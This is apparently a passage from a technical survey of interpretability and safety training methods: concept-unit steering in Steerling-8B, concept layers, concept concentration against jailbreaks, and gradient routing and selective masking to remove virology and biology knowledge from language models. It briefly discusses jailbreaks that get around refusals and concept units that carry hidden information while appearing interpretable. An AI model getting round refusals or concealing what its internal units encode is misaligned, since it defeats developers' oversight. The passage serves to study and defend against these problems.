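Guide Labs used the same general test as Wu and colleagues' earlier comparison of steering methods, scoring concept presence and text quality from 0 to 2. Over 72 random concepts, steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. The combined scores were 1.02 for steering and 1.16 for prompting.

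According to Guide Labs, the cause was that no concept vectors had been added during the model's training. Guide Labs therefore ran four short phases in which it added vectors at suitable tokens and trained the model to activate the right unit and produce related words. After these phases and the rest of the final training stage, steering reached a combined score of 1.15, about the same as prompting on the earlier version. Steering evidently requires both a known location and later layers that respond to changes there.

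Suppressing a concept caused the same problem that Fraser and Wielopolski had with red and cyan. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words like "ISBN" and "Publisher", but raised the scores of unrelated words on the opposite side, such as "problem" and "breakpoint". Guide Labs now subtracts a concept's contribution only from words whose scores the concept would raise. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts that contributed to harmful outputs and suppressing them.

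### What a unit carries besides its name

A concept unit outputs a number, so it can carry more information than whether the concept is present. Suppose the "sport" unit outputs 0.8 for tennis and 0.9 for football. The concept loss penalises both values only slightly, but the task loss favours keeping the difference if it helps to predict the next word. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The model would calculate the unit's effect correctly, but the name would describe only part of what the unit contains.

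In a forum post about *Steerling-8B*, a critic worries that training units to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The linear path from the units to the output partly addresses this concern, because changing a unit's reading directly changes the word scores, but the reading may still not correspond to the concept it is labelled with.

Rounding every reading to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between tennis and football. But combinations of units could still carry hidden information, since 20 yes-or-no units have over a million possible patterns. Rounding would also discard real differences in degree.

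As another remedy, Koh and colleagues trained the layers after the bottleneck on the true labels instead of the units' readings, so that those layers couldn't learn to use extra information in the readings. Guide Labs did this for part of its training. The output layer always received the true labels for the named concepts at first, and this later fell to half the time.

An experiment with a smaller model measured how much this helped. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's most strongly promoted words matched its name. The rating reached about 3.7 when the share of true labels stayed at half, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero. The model's general abilities were about the same in both cases, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

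In the final stage of training, Guide Labs reduced the share to zero, because no labels are available when people use the model. The rating for Steerling-8B stayed at about 3.8, which suggests that units keep matching their names once training has established the match. However, the learning rate was also falling to zero, which limited how far the units could drift.

Guide Labs also restricts each token to 32 named and 128 free concepts, which leaves fewer combinations for hidden information. A separate penalty reduces the correlation between the named and free parts but, like the classifier that Sun and colleagues used, misses nonlinear relations. The measured dependence still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run and fell by only 19% in the final stage.

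The free concepts can store information that the named concepts don't cover. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports free concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Without free concepts, training would be more likely to store these distinctions in units named for unrelated concepts.

### Adding a concept layer to a trained model

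In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) insert a layer into an existing model because training a new one is expensive. They run the name or description of each concept through the first part of the model and use the resulting latent vector, scaled to length one, as the concept's direction. The new layer calculates the component of a text's latent vector along each direction, then rebuilds the vector from these components alone. The later layers learn to work with the rebuilt vectors by imitating the original model.

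Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). A latent vector of (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2 along each, and the layer rebuilds it as (2, 1, 0). It loses the third entry because both directions have a zero there. If a user sets the second component to zero and keeps the first at 2, the rebuilt vector becomes (2, −1.5, 0). When concepts have similar directions, editing one component can therefore change the vector by a surprisingly large amount.

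Bidusa and Markovitch tested the method on a small sentence encoder with six layers and 384-dimensional vectors, using 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories. Accuracy on three classification tasks stayed within about 0.4 points of the original model's or improved slightly, and the altered models gave the same answer as the original for 93 to 99% of texts.

These results show that the tasks don't need all 384 dimensions. They are weaker evidence about the role of the named concepts, because the rebuilt vector keeps everything that varies within the space spanned by the 100 directions, named or not. A comparison with 100 random directions would show whether the choice of concepts affects accuracy. The method also has no free units, which a text generator would probably need.

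### Gathering a concept without choosing its place

A developer who wants to remove harmful behaviour may not care which direction the concept lies along, as long as there is only one. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, concept concentration. GPT-4o rewrites the training responses so that each one identifies any unsafe concepts in the request, checks them, and only then answers or refuses. The developer fine-tunes a model on these responses and applies an existing method for changing its latent vectors.

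The paper argues that this makes harmful and harmless requests easier to separate with a linear boundary. The conference version, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (2026), reports that the method significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), including kinds absent from training, while performance on mathematics and coding remained strong. The written safety check, rather than any change in the latent space, may explain part of this improvement.

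Yang and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that completely erasing a concept, including its nonlinear traces, leaves no useful vector. The theorem as stated in the 2025 version is too strong. If the first entry of a vector holds the concept and the second holds unrelated information, replacing the first with its average erases the concept and leaves the second intact. Complete erasure removes other useful information when that information is entangled with the concept, as profession is with gender.

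According to a second result, training a model both to identify the concept and to answer aligns the concept's linear information with the direction the model uses to identify it. The proof assumes separate linear outputs for the two tasks, whereas the experiments use fine-tuned ordinary language models. The proof also doesn't rule out nonlinear traces of the concept elsewhere. Even when the linear information is concentrated in one direction, that direction is determined by training, so the developer still has to find it afterwards.

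## Gradient routing, which fixes the place without a penalty

A penalty raises the loss when a network represents a concept in the wrong place. Gradient routing leaves the loss alone and controls which parts of the network each training example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues used it in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to make a chosen group of units learn a particular topic, so that a developer can later delete the topic by deleting those units.

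### Masking one of two units

During training, backpropagation calculates a gradient for each unit, and the weights that feed the unit change in proportion to it. Gradient routing multiplies this gradient by a number α, which the designer sets for each unit and each kind of example. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting it to 0 stops the example from changing the weights that feed the unit. Every unit still contributes to the network's output as usual.

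Suppose two units each output 0.2 for a labelled example, the network adds their outputs, and the correct answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each unit is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, one step of ordinary training raises both units to 0.5. With a mask of (1, 0), the same step raises the first unit to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.2. Further training raises the first unit to 0.8, where the total output is 1. Deleting the first unit then cuts the output to 0.2.

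If a penalty of ½h₂² replaces the mask, where h₂ is the second unit's output, the second unit's gradient becomes −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Its output therefore still rises at first, to 0.4, but over many steps it falls to 0 and the first unit's output rises to 1. The penalty acts on the second unit's output and leaves all the weights free to change. The mask blocks new learning in the second unit but doesn't remove what the unit already contributes.

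### Ten digits in two halves

Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, with a latent vector of 32 numbers. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. To check for leakage, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. The table gives that decoder's average error per pixel.

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
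|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, with a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The split worked only when Cloud and colleagues combined routing with penalties. The essential one was an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all 32 numbers. Blocking the other digits' gradients isn't enough to keep them out, because an autoencoder trained only on digits 5 to 9 still encodes the others well enough to rebuild them. The L1 penalty applies to both halves for every digit. For a 3, the mask blocks the reconstruction gradient in the second half, so the penalties can shrink those numbers towards zero. The L1 penalty therefore has a similar effect to a repulsion term.

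In a similar test on photographs from 100 classes, routing produced the split and the L1 penalty only sharpened it. But the classifier became significantly less accurate, and brief checks suggested that routing was the cause.

### A coordinate for California

The experiment closest to anchoring used a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Wherever the next token was "California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradients in layers 6 to 18 for every coordinate of the residual stream except the first. They ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector lined up with that coordinate. "California" came first, and "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were in the top ten, although gradients had been blocked only for "California".

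Subtracting 30 from the coordinate after layer 10 steered the model towards the topic. Four of five steered samples mentioned California, and none of the five unsteered samples did. The mask determines which coordinate the concept uses but not its sign, and here the concept ended up at the negative end. The steered text was often confused, and one sample called Californian wine "the third largest industry in Florida".

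The top 300 tokens also included "Japan", "London" and "almonds", so the coordinate seems to represent places in general as well as California. The ranking doesn't measure how much information about California remains in the other coordinates. Measuring that would require a probe like those used on GN-GloVe.

### Deleting virology

To remove a whole topic, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on web text and some papers relevant to bioweapons. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons.

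| Text | Loss before deletion | Change after deletion | Change after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text even more than on virology text. The last column shows the result after 32 steps of training on ordinary text to repair the damage, followed by 20 steps on two virology examples to test whether the knowledge would return. An increase of 0.182 means the model gave the correct token about 17% less probability on average in virology text, compared with 3% less in ordinary text. The second row shows that the effect extends well beyond the routed words.

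The removal is therefore selective only after repair. By contrast, weight ablation in the colour autoencoder with a reserved axis spared unrelated colours immediately, but that network was far smaller and its task far simpler.

### Absorption and missing labels

Developers could instead filter labelled dangerous text out of the training data, but the network would still learn from any dangerous passages that were not labelled. Cloud and colleagues propose that routing handles missing labels better because of an effect they call absorption: once labelled examples have built up a feature in the chosen region, the network also uses that feature for similar unlabelled examples, so it is less likely to learn the feature elsewhere.

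The two-unit example shows how this could work. After training on labelled examples, the first unit outputs 0.8 and the second 0.2. If a similar example arrives without a label, the network already gives the correct answer of 1, so the error and both gradients are zero. A filtered network never had the labelled examples, so both of its units still output 0.2, and the unlabelled example raises both outputs.

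Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, targeting stories about trees and forests. Whenever some of these stories lacked labels, routing removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering. But performance on other stories fell, and it fell further as the amount of routed data grew. When all the target stories were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

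Absorption requires the chosen region to help process unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues also tried a design with one set of feed-forward layers for labelled tree stories and another for everything else. Unlabelled tree stories trained only the second set, and deleting the first removed none of what the network had learned about the topic unless every tree story was labelled.

### Selective gradient masking

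In the two-unit example, the original mask protects the weights leading into the second unit, but the weights leading out of it can still change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with selective gradient masking. For text on the topic, the method calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the updates to all weights outside the topic's region. For text that is clearly unrelated to the topic, it switches the region off, so the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

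They first tried to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, the model after deletion did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, only 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining weights, compared with 100%, by definition, for filtering. Leakage stayed at or below about 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

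The same experiment provides the most direct evidence for absorption. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the Spanish region than English text did, but the two languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network. If absorption is working as proposed, the Spanish updates outside the Spanish region must do little to teach Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

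A more realistic test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had given each article one topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain unlabelled biology. The weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is the share of an ordinary model's training that could be skipped while still reaching a loss as low as the method's. It should be high for biology and low for everything else.

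| Compute penalty (%) | Biology | Related topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the computation saved on biology is used to train on other articles. Shilov and colleagues give the 5% figure as 6% elsewhere. They argue that masking offers the better trade-off because, at any given loss on other topics, it produces a higher biology loss than either filter. But at the end of training, a developer who chose masking over the weak filter would gain four points of removal in biology and lose 31 points in related topics. That is worthwhile only if the biology knowledge the weak filter leaves behind is dangerous.

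Masking was about as hard to reverse as filtering. Fine-tuning on a mixture that was half biology took 350 steps to restore ordinary performance after masking or strict filtering, and 325 after weak filtering. It took 50 steps after representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's latent vectors for the target topic.

Developers might also want to keep the full model for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers. Under the settings above, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

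### Several topics and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives each sensitive topic its own small module in every layer. For example, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time. One training run then yields a model for any combination of topics, whereas filtering needs a new run for each combination.

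With complete labels, the method gave results close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. So did a simpler approach that trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small adapter for each topic. The methods differed when half the training data for an 800-million-parameter model had no labels. After removal, the modular model performed on the removed topics like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and adapters.

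Roland and colleagues attribute this advantage to absorption but say that nobody has yet confirmed the explanation directly. They also leave open what happens when labelling errors aren't random, such as when a classifier misses one whole kind of dangerous text. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied the method to its production models by July 2026.

These methods all require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They add eight experts to each layer, then update only the new experts on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. Two penalties on the router steer hazardous text towards the new experts and general text away from them.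 After deleting the new experts, they apply a light version of RMU to target the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The cleaned-up version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 80.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology with the new experts and 32.4% without them. Guessing gives 25%. On general exam questions, it scored 80.1% with the experts and 77.2% without them. The original model had scored 82.4% on the general questions, so the whole procedure lowered that score by about five points.

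Routing accounted for less of the drop in the biology score in another model, Intern-S2. Deleting the new experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the post-hoc cleanup then lowered it to 29.6%. Routing can evidently leave much of the knowledge behind once it has spread through a network.

Jin and colleagues also report that removal survives further training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on hazardous biology with their method and 78.3% with RMU alone. They reattached the new experts for the fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards, which is a fair test of a developer's own later training. But someone who downloads the public model would have to fine-tune it without those experts.

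### Routing compared with anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski announced plans to compare Sparse Concept Anchoring with gradient routing but had not reported a comparison by September 2026. z0u's project repository calls gradient routing the closest existing method but doesn't compare results. The published experiments are too different to rank the two methods. Gradient routing has removed topics from language models with billions of parameters, while anchoring has removed a colour from a tiny autoencoder.

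A developer can calculate in advance how far deleting routed units will move the latent vectors, just as with an anchored axis. Repulsion keeps this movement small for unrelated inputs, but a gradient mask alone does not, which may be why deleting the virology neurons hurt performance on ordinary text so much. Selective gradient masking addresses this by switching the routed units off for unrelated text during training.

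A fair comparison would train the same network once with gradient routing and once with a penalty, using the same labels, and measure leakage and damage before any repair. The colour transformer would suit this, because Cloud and colleagues have already tied a word to one coordinate of a residual stream. The comparison could also test the two methods together, since a mask restricts which weights can change while a penalty shapes the latent vectors, and the digit autoencoder needed both.
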